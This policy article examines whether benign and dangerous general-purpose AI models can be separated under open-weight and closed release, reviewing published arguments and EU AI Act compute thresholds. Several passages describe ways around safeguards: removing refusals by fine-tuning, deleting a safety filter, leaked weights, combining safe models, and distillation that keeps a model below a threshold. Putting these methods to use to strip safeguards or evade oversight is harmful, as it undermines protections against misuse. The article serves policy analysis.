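# Can benign and dangerous general-purpose AI models be separated? Open and closed release compared

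## General-purpose models, open and closed release, and where a line could be drawn

A general-purpose AI model has been trained broadly enough to do many different tasks, and other people can build it into their own products. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People mostly use these models for harmless tasks, but the same models can also help someone write malicious software or plan work with a dangerous virus. Governments and developers would therefore like to treat harmless models more lightly than dangerous ones. How far they can do so depends partly on how the developer releases a model. Under closed release, the developer keeps the model on servers it controls and offers it as a service. Under open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

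### What a model is made of

This account of how developers build general-purpose models follows the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 experts survey the research. A model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units that each pass numbers to units in the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Anyone who has the full set of weights can run, copy and change the model.

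During training, a language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure.

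A general-purpose model is trained on text from across the internet, including computer code, chemistry lessons and papers on viruses. It learns from all of this text with one set of weights rather than a separate program for each subject, so the same model can write software, tutor a chemistry student and answer questions about how a virus spreads. A developer who does not want a model to know a subject can try data filtering, which means removing texts on that subject before training starts.

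Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller amount of data, to change its behaviour or add to its knowledge. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical images, or a language community on its own texts. Developers use the same family of methods for refusal training, rewarding the model for declining harmful requests. This changes the model's responses but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests instead. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of such training it can withstand.

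"Safeguard" here means anything that stops people from using a model for harm, and not all safeguards are in the weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters that block harmful requests or answers are part of the system, as are account monitoring and bans. A person who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters on the developer's servers. Even if the developer publishes filters alongside the weights, the person running the model decides whether to switch them on.

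Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the teacher's outputs, so it can work on a closed model too. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples.

Email is an everyday example of dual use. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that people can use a language model to correct grammar and translate, or for phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Writing a fluent message takes the same skill whether the sender is a bank or someone posing as the bank. The term dual-use capability usually refers to graver cases, such as knowledge of virology or an ability to find flaws in software, where the legitimate work is valuable and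 the possible harm is serious.

### From private use to full publication

Developers can release a model in several ways, though debates often present only two. Most later work adapts a scale from Solaiman's paper, written at Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for sharing models. Solaiman arranged systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022 along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with a separate step for fine-tuning through a service. The table below merges the two scales into five steps.

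| Step | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still see | What it can still change | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private use | Nothing directly | All use, since it is internal | Everything | Everything |
| Hosted service | Send requests and get answers | Requests, answers and accounts | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | Any user's access, or the whole model |
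| Hosted service with fine-tuning | Also train a variant on the developer's servers | Also the examples used for training | The same, and the rules for variants | Also any variant |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and pass on the model by themselves | At most the number of downloads, and not the use | Only new versions, which users may ignore | Its own download page, but no copy already taken |
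| Weights, data and code | Also study and rework the training itself | No more than with weights alone | No more than with weights alone | No more than with weights alone |

At the closed end, outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo at all. The image generator Midjourney v7 is available only through its maker's application. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. In all the hosted cases, the developer keeps the weights and the user sees only the model's output.

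A developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit how many requests a user makes, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk. The developer still can't see everything users do. For example, it sees a request for a persuasive letter but not where the letter is sent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.AI, similarly describes hosting providers' view of actual downstream uses as narrow.

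A fine-tuning service falls between open and closed release. The customer supplies examples and gets a variant of the model that behaves differently, but the variant runs on the developer's machines. The developer can review the examples before training and delete the variant afterwards.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, because the developer can no longer update filters, cut off users or shut the system down on a copy that someone has taken. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control your dealings with the helper while others give you one to take home.

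People who download an open model can do more than fine-tune it. In its 2024 report on openly available weights, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described several techniques that need no new data. A user can store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, remove some of the weights, or merge several models into one. The user can also keep every prompt on a private machine. This benefits a hospital or a bank with confidential records, but it also prevents the developer from noticing misuse.

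Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one. A platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, though a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere. Sometimes there is no central page to take down. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a system in which users share files directly with each other.

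Not everyone who can download a model can run it, however. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release (which parts of a system a developer makes available) from access (whether people have the resources and skill to use them). The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a household owns. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is somebody to receive a legal takedown request. So a company that rents out computers may keep some control over a very large open model even after its developer has lost it, but nobody has that control over a small model that runs on a laptop.

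Full publication adds the training data and code to the weights, which lets outsiders examine what went into the model and try to repeat the training. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, released its GPT-J model in this way. Many people call any downloadable model "open source", but most such releases include neither training data nor training code. "Open-weight" is more accurate, and it covers any public release of weights. Developers already lose control of a model when they release its weights, so publishing the data and code as well matters less for separating benign from dangerous models.

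Developers can also move along the scale over time or stop between two steps. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months while studying possible harms. This kind of staged release depends on the weights not leaking between stages. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Developers can instead give weights only to vetted researchers. Solaiman judged this restriction technically unreliable, since a recipient can pass the files on, but still thought it a barrier worth having.

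### Four places to draw a line

The main possible criteria for separating benign models from dangerous ones are intended use, trained behaviour, capability and access. Intended use is set out in a document, while trained behaviour and capability are properties of the model's weights. Access depends on who controls the servers or the model files.

Intended use is what the developer says the model is for and what the licence or terms of service forbid. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses the example of Meta, which prohibited military applications in the licence terms for its open-weight models. Such terms don't change the model itself, which is identical for permitted and forbidden users.

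One line could be drawn by trained behaviour, meaning how a model responds to harmful requests. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that developers try to steer models away from subjects such as weapons and drug-making. By this standard, a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is benign, even if it learned the relevant chemistry in pre-training.

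Capability is what a model can do once a user gets past its refusals. According to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the Chinese company Tencent drew a line based on capability in November 2026, when it reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. If the reduction worked as intended, a user who got past Hy4's refusals would have less cyber capability to use. To apply such a line consistently, a developer or regulator needs a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or restrictions begin.

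Access restrictions limit who may use a model. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. In principle, this approach allows for a model of any level of danger, because the line is drawn between users. Tiered access extends the approach by giving users different capabilities or safeguards on the same model, depending on their need and how much the developer trusts them.

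Actual policies often combine these. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, which the technology news site IT之家 described in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek sorts its models into three levels by capability, and the level determines whether the public gets the weights. It may release the weights of a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model. A model that matches or beats the best open one, but falls short of the world's best, needs strict mitigations, explicit approval and a test with its guardrails removed before its weights are released. DeepSeek withholds the weights of a model at or above the world frontier unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety. It sets these levels by comparison with other models rather than by a fixed amount of dangerous ability.

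Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. In its report, NTIA considered how much risk open weights add compared with the same kind of model behind a service and with other technologies such as search engines, and how much a new release adds compared with the weights already in circulation. It also cautioned that even when the marginal risk is low, the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish an unsafe one.

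### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For several years, developers could put off much of this because the strongest models were closed and the downloadable ones were clearly weaker. That changed in steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came close to a leading OpenAI model on several tests, and in August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Reuters reported in *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (in effect, weights) and that Moonshot claimed its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, independent testing largely confirmed Moonshot's results and placed K3 just behind the best closed models, which by then were only months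 ahead.

A capability that a developer judges too dangerous for general release may therefore soon appear in a model that anyone can download. Developers and governments were already reacting by the second half of 2026. In July, more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Ding and Anderson reported that China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the world's most downloaded open-weight families, announced its newest flagship model without releasing the weights.

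## The arguments for and against the possibility of separation

Some critics think governments and developers can't usefully sort general-purpose models into benign and dangerous ones, at least once outsiders hold the weights. Their argument has four premises:

1. The ability that makes a model useful for legitimate work is the same ability that makes it useful for harm.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can change what the model is called and which requests it refuses.
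3. Nobody can count or recall the copies of a model's weights.
4. A classification therefore restrains only the people who would have complied anyway.

If all four are true, a government can still label a model dangerous, but this will have little effect on the people the government most wants to stop.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument that separation is impossible. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote the essay in reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can make a useful one that is also impossible to misuse. A developer can put the model behind a narrow service such as ChatGPT, but Howard argued that this only gives everyone who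 wants money or power a reason to get hold of the full model, whose weights are very easy to copy. He expected some people to try theft, bribery or blackmail, and others to spend the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train their own. He called trying to control AI this way pointless, and he wanted governments to regulate the use of models but not their training.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model is never given, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. This argument supports the claim that useful and harmful abilities are the same, and it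 applies to closed models as much as to open ones because it doesn't depend on anyone copying or altering weights.

The best-known case on the other side, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), agrees with the critics that people who download a model can get around its safeguards and that a developer can't undo a release. It still concludes that developers should keep the weights of some highly capable models private. The two sides disagree less about what happens to published weights than about whether some models are dangerous enough to treat differently and whether imperfect control is worth having.

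### Whether useful and harmful abilities are the same

Software security is a good example for the critics. Attackers look for the same flaws in a program that defenders look for and fix, and both rely on a general skill at reading and writing code. Removing a model's ability to find flaws would probably make it a worse programmer, which few customers would accept.

Separation looks easier in virology, because some of the harm depends on specialised knowledge that most users never need. For example, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, would rule out detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal in every context. A model without that knowledge could still write software, translate a contract or explain how vaccines work. The loss would mainly affect a small number of researchers, whom a developer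 might serve separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor also used biology as an example, but drew the opposite conclusion. They thought information on creating pathogens was already easy to find on the internet, and that the hard parts for an attacker were getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions about these steps are ordinary biology questions. To be sure that a model could never help an attacker, its developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions.

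Removing specialised virology knowledge from a model could make an attack harder, though not impossible, for someone who lacks that knowledge. It would achieve much less against someone whose main problem is laboratory skill. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a model may work out harmful information from harmless material, so even careful removal could be incomplete. Virology therefore seems easier to separate than software security, though reasoning alone can't establish how much easier.

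Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed for exceptions, such as sexual imagery of children. It is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse such requests. They originally listed intimate images made without a person's consent too, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that nothing available to the model shows whether the person consented. A developer can prevent such images only by making the model refuse all requests for nudity. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought this trade-off was worthwhile for many developers, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify.

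That correction changes the argument, because the model lacks context in both cases and the cases differ in how much legitimate use the developer gives up. On this view, the first premise is about how much legitimate use is lost through separation. The loss varies from subject to subject, and even a large one does not make separation impossible. In a reply to the essay, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) similarly argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

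Even if useful and harmful abilities are identical, models differ in how much of them they have. A small model that writes clumsy code is of little use to a defender or an attacker. A government can therefore coherently treat weak models as benign and strong ones as potentially dangerous, without separating good uses from bad ones within any single model. Howard's comparison of models to pens and computers shows that no model comes with a guarantee against misuse, but not that all models are equally dangerous. However, restricting models by overall strength also keeps the strong ones from the many people who would use them well.

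A developer can try to avoid that problem by sorting users instead of models. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a system that judges only the text of a request will always restrict some legitimate users and let through some harmful requests, and adversaries can easily invent a respectable reason for asking. The paper proposes checking facts about the user that are harder to fake, such as membership of a research institution. Developers of closed models can also review an account's past activity. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this far easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes an actual attack. They also noted that, in 2024, developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked. Developers cannot make any of these checks when people run a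 model on their own machines.

### What a person can change with the weights

The premise about labels and refusals is the easiest to defend. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Users can also train refusals away, as later experiments have tested in detail. Licence terms are weaker still. Seger and colleagues note that breaches are difficult to track once a model is freely available, and that someone planning serious harm is unlikely to worry about breaking a licence.

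Howard observed that an open model could have exactly the same training and data as an officially approved closed model and still not offer the same safety guarantee, because anyone could retrain it afterwards. Tests done before release therefore describe the closed model that people will actually use, but people may use retrained versions of the open model that were never tested.

The premise is much weaker for an ability that a model never had. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses it, so someone with enough skill can bring it back. Data filtering is meant to remove it, as is unlearning, which is further training to erase something a model has already learned. But Siddiqui and colleagues caution that several studies have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that can re-emerge.

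A person with the weights can still try to teach the model what it lacks. Seger and colleagues expected this to be harder than removing a filter, because the person must assemble suitable data and have the computing power and skill to train on it. They thought someone with the equivalent of a graduate course in machine learning would have enough skill for fine-tuning, though experience would help. People can also connect a model to tools that supply what its training left out. ChemCrow, for example, combines a language model with 17 chemistry tools, and its developers noted that it could lower barriers for non-experts.

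Anyone who holds a model's weights can change nearly everything about it, but some changes take minutes and others may take a serious research effort. To make their case, the critics must show that a change is not only possible but easy enough for the people a government is worried about. Experiments are needed to determine whether adding knowledge the model lacks is that easy.

### Copies, stolen and published

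Few people dispute that published weights can't be recalled. Seger and colleagues explain why updates don't solve the problem either. People usually install a software update because it improves the product or protects them from harm. But a safety update to an AI model often removes abilities, so users who want those abilities have a reason to keep the old version.

This premise is also true of closed models if someone steals the weights, so a developer that keeps its weights private can enforce its rules only as long as the weights stay secure. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and a week later the weights leaked onto the internet. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent, because the files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes. The largest models are now bigger, but each still fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

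Publication gives a model to everyone at once, whereas a government or company that steals one to get ahead of its rivals has a strong incentive to keep it to itself. The number of people who can misuse a stolen model may therefore stay small for a long time. Howard treated it as obvious that copies would spread from friend to friend. Copies of LLaMA did spread, but that won't necessarily happen every time.

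A rival can also build an equivalent model without stealing anything, and this gets cheaper as methods and chips improve. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, the strongest language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model could in theory have been trained for $450,000. Withholding a dangerous model's weights therefore delays rivals, but perhaps not for long. Howard argued that governments couldn't even limit the computing power used for training, since volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, though he admitted that this would be difficult to organise.

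Because copies of published weights are permanent, a classification can help control the weights only if it is made before publication, while the developer still holds the only copy. Critics tend to stress the time after release, and Seger and colleagues the time before it, so they can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact.

### Who a classification restrains

The conclusion that a classification binds only those who would comply anyway is too strong. Burglars ignore the law, but people still lock their doors because a lock stops some burglars and slows down others. Siddiqui and colleagues make a similar point about methods for limiting capability, which they say are often imperfect in practice. They believe progress on these methods can matter for real problems even if nobody reaches the goal.

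How much partial compliance helps depends on the kind of harm. Fraud grows with the number of people who commit it, so a measure that deters nine out of ten potential fraudsters prevents a lot of fraud. The same success rate would not be enough if the tenth person could start a pandemic. Seger and colleagues illustrate this worry with Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. They estimated that its largest version cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but between 0.2 and 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one critical flaw in an infrastructure system might not need many answers. The critics' conclusion is therefore most convincing for the catastrophic harms that worry governments most.

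The premise also fails to distinguish users from developers. Most of those who would ignore a classification are users, whom a government may never identify. But developers decide whether to publish a powerful model's weights, and there are few of them, whom a government can identify and penalize. A rule that binds developers can work even if no malicious user obeys it.

Not every developer answers to the same government, though. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal and a supporter of open weights, turns this into a test in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other existing tools, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. The block would fail his test if people could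 download a similar model from another country. This test is a better version of the critics' premise because it depends on how much a particular restriction achieves.

Howard's alternative, holding people liable for harmful uses, faces the same objection he raised against controlling models. A lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone willing to steal a model or build a weapon with it. His partial answer was to protect the places where harm would happen, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. Those protections work against people who break the law, whichever model they use. He thought this would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

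Howard also objected to control because the few companies with full access to the most powerful models may become more powerful than any state. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that weights will leak, since a model that everyone can get doesn't concentrate power. He would reply that leaks favour the rich and the unscrupulous. That is plausible, but it concerns who gains from separation, and a government could accept it and still believe that separation is technically possible.

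### The case for withholding some models

Seger and colleagues thought open release had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI so far. In their view, the models of 2023 arguably didn't yet pose the most extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. But they were concerned that models might soon do so, and argued that some of these should not be open "at least initially". They thought such models might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences.

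Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publication favours attackers more with AI than with software. They were answering the usual argument that openness helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does with ordinary software. They drew on an earlier analysis by Shevlane and Dafoe, in which the balance depends on whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway, whether it can use it, how many people will help to look for solutions, how well the solutions work and how easily they spread. Attackers can often find a flaw in ordinary software by themselves, and its developers can usually fix it completely and send the fix to everyone automatically. AI researchers often can't identify the source of a model's bad behaviour, their fixes tend to be partial, and users of an open model may never install them. The balance varies by model and by field, so a government can't decide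 what to do about a particular release from this general conclusion alone.

They also argued that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as giving outside auditors special access or releasing a model in stages. Howard would have regarded this as another form of limited access to a model that insiders can use in full.

By the following year there was more agreement than these two positions suggest. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) is a statement from a meeting of experts with a wide range of views, including Seger. They accepted open models as a lasting part of the field, but thought a small subset, mainly of future models, might need more restricted release. They saw the main dispute as how to draw practical lines in specific cases. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly shouldn't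 have, though they called this judgement tentative. More recently, *Beyond the Binary* accepted the critics' premise that nobody can contain a model after release, and still recommended publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks.

Buytaert's position in July 2026 was close to this. He had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model made mass-casualty harm much easier, but believed one eventually would. He also reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had denied wanting a ban on open weights and had called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both men assume that some models are dangerous in a way that others aren't. The remaining questions are where the line is and who has to prove which side a model is on.

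### Task-specific and general-purpose systems in law

Separating general-purpose models from systems that do a single job is one way to narrow the problem. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that lawmakers often fail to make this distinction and write rules that suit only one of the two. A task-specific system predicts a particular outcome, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Its developers train it on past examples with known results. Both the developers and the regulator know its purpose from the start, so the regulator can ask whether it is accurate and whether it discriminates.

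A general-purpose model has no single intended task for a regulator to start from. The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, and each use has its own risks. Evaluators can't test it against one task, and their results may change when someone fine-tunes the model or words the prompts differently. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for the model itself tend to be broad but shallow. Its many uses share only technical features, such as size and training compute, which are often poor indicators of harm.

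They therefore want most regulation to target uses and consequences, as Howard did, but they are more careful about the exceptions. They would let a government regulate a model based on a technical feature when three conditions are met: rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They accept that punishing people afterwards may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage. They also see problems with liability that Howard passed over. After several companies in different countries have fine-tuned and adapted an open model, a court may struggle to work out whose change caused the harm.

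The distinction between general-purpose and task-specific models is useful, but it doesn't separate benign systems from dangerous ones. Single-purpose systems can be dangerous too. Seger and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers repurposed narrow tools from the pharmaceutical industry to help design chemical weapons. A company also can't make a general-purpose model task-specific by describing it that way. Wang and colleagues still count a model as general-purpose after fine-tuning for one prediction task, because it keeps its broad abilities. A hospital assistant built on an open-weight chatbot, for example, is intended for medical use but still has a chatbot's weights.

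### Judging models one at a time

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that people can misuse several models in combination even when each is safe on its own. Testing a model alone therefore can't show that releasing it is harmless, because the risk depends partly on which other models people can use with it. Testers would need to try it together with the best models already available, and test again as new ones appear. If a new combination turns out to be dangerous, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can withdraw a model after an open-weight release.

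Some criteria for separating benign from dangerous models make sense under both open and closed release, while others depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A rule about intended use makes sense under either, as long as everyone understands that it restricts people and doesn't change the model. A distinction based on refusals makes sense while the developer runs the model, but once the weights are published it describes only unmodified copies. Access rules also need someone who can turn users away. Capability is the only criterion that stays with the weights, but a regulator has to specify how much capability counts as dangerous, and in combination with which tools and other models.

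A regulator would still need to know how much dangerous capability survives an attempt to remove it, how much useful ability is lost, and how much money and skill someone would need to restore the dangerous capability. Only experiments on actual models can measure these. If restoring it takes an afternoon and a rented computer, the critics are right for practical purposes, even though the line between benign and dangerous capabilities was coherent. Seger and colleagues have a much stronger case if it takes a specialist team and millions of dollars.

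## How laws, official definitions and licences have drawn the line

Lawmakers have had to write rules without waiting for such experiments. Most have relied on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Some have tried to describe dangerous abilities directly, and developers have used licences to forbid harmful uses. All of these rules have to deal with weights that anyone can download and modified copies of them.

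### The EU's two compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, whose chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, defines such a model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't measure this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even if it was trained with ten times as much compute, and a smaller model with unusually broad abilities falls inside it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement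 on them.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, and its own examples show why. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because its training on 3.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model with only 600 million parameters is above the threshold because its training on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission chose compute anyway because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

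The Act's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps this figure. The provider of such a model, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

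The EU draws its line by capability, and the compute threshold only determines who has the burden of proof. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, even if training hasn't ended. The provider can argue that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, but must prove it. The Commission can also add a model to the class when its compute is below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

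The Commission expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise over time. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for adjusting the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. These adjustments suit a law about the most advanced models better than one about dangerous models. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's network today will still be able to do so in three years, unless hospitals improve their defences. By then it may be far behind the best models, and its provider could ask the Commission to remove it from the class. DeepSeek's policy of comparing each model with its rivals has the same weakness.

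A provider can't take its model out of the systemic-risk class by adding safeguards, because the Commission rejects arguments based on mitigations. The provider has to show that the model would pose no systemic risk without them. Refusal training therefore doesn't make a model benign under EU law. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The Commission's position on data filtering is less clear. The guidelines list data curation among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities, but a regulator could also regard it as a mitigation. A developer that had kept dangerous virology out of its training data would need to know which view the Commission takes.

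### What the EU asks of developers who publish weights

Open-weight developers have fewer duties, but only if their models fall below the systemic-risk line. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts them from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying it to companies that build on their models. Those outside the EU also needn't appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the weights reveal little about either. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and are already transparent, but it has not found that they are harmless.

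A model qualifies only if its weights are published under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without payment. A licence fails if it allows only research use, or if it requires a company to seek further permission once it has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences appear to fail for the second reason, because they require a separate agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission accepts proportionate terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety. A developer may also verify who its users are for security reasons, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

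Above the line, providers of open and closed models have the same duties, but some of these achieve less once a model has been published. A provider must protect its model from theft, which is unnecessary when anyone can download the file. The Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall wouldn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. A provider must also keep reducing risks throughout a model's life, but later fixes wouldn't reach those copies either. The duties to test a model and reduce its risks before release work equally well for open and closed models.

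A developer can also forbid the use of its model in the EU. If it does so clearly, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. The Commission can then hold that company responsible for the product, but this doesn't stop a person from ignoring the restriction and running the weights privately.

### When someone else modifies a model

If a provider keeps training its own model, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. An outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indication, and treats the modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't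 know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission was still giving this test in April 2026 and doesn't appear to have changed it since.

When it published the guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet this criterion. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the safety duties.

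A calculation shows how these thresholds work. Engineers often estimate the compute for training a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N is then the number of active parameters. Take a model with 49 billion active parameters. The token counts below are assumptions chosen for illustration, not figures for a real model.

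| Training | Assumed tokens | Approximate compute | Position under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter original training | 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the systemic-risk threshold |
| Longer original training | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the systemic-risk threshold |
| Fine-tuning by an outsider | 300 million | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | Far below one third of either original |

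The two original models have the same design, and the calculation does not measure what either has learned. The extra ten trillion tokens might be laboratory protocols or cooking blogs. The longer training probably makes the model somewhat better overall, so compute is a reasonable first filter, but there is no reason to expect a dangerous ability to appear at exactly 10^25 FLOP.

The result also depends on how the developer counts. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so the shorter training could have taken as much as 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the longer as little as 8.2 × 10^24. Either model could therefore be on the other side of the line. The Commission gives the formula, with N as the total number of parameters, only for models that use all their parameters at once. If the example model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number for N would give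 an answer about 20 times too high.

Distillation causes a bigger problem for the proxy. A developer must count the compute it uses to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. A student model can therefore stay below the threshold while acquiring some of the abilities of a teacher far above it. The Commission can still designate the student as a systemic-risk model, but someone must first notice what it can do.

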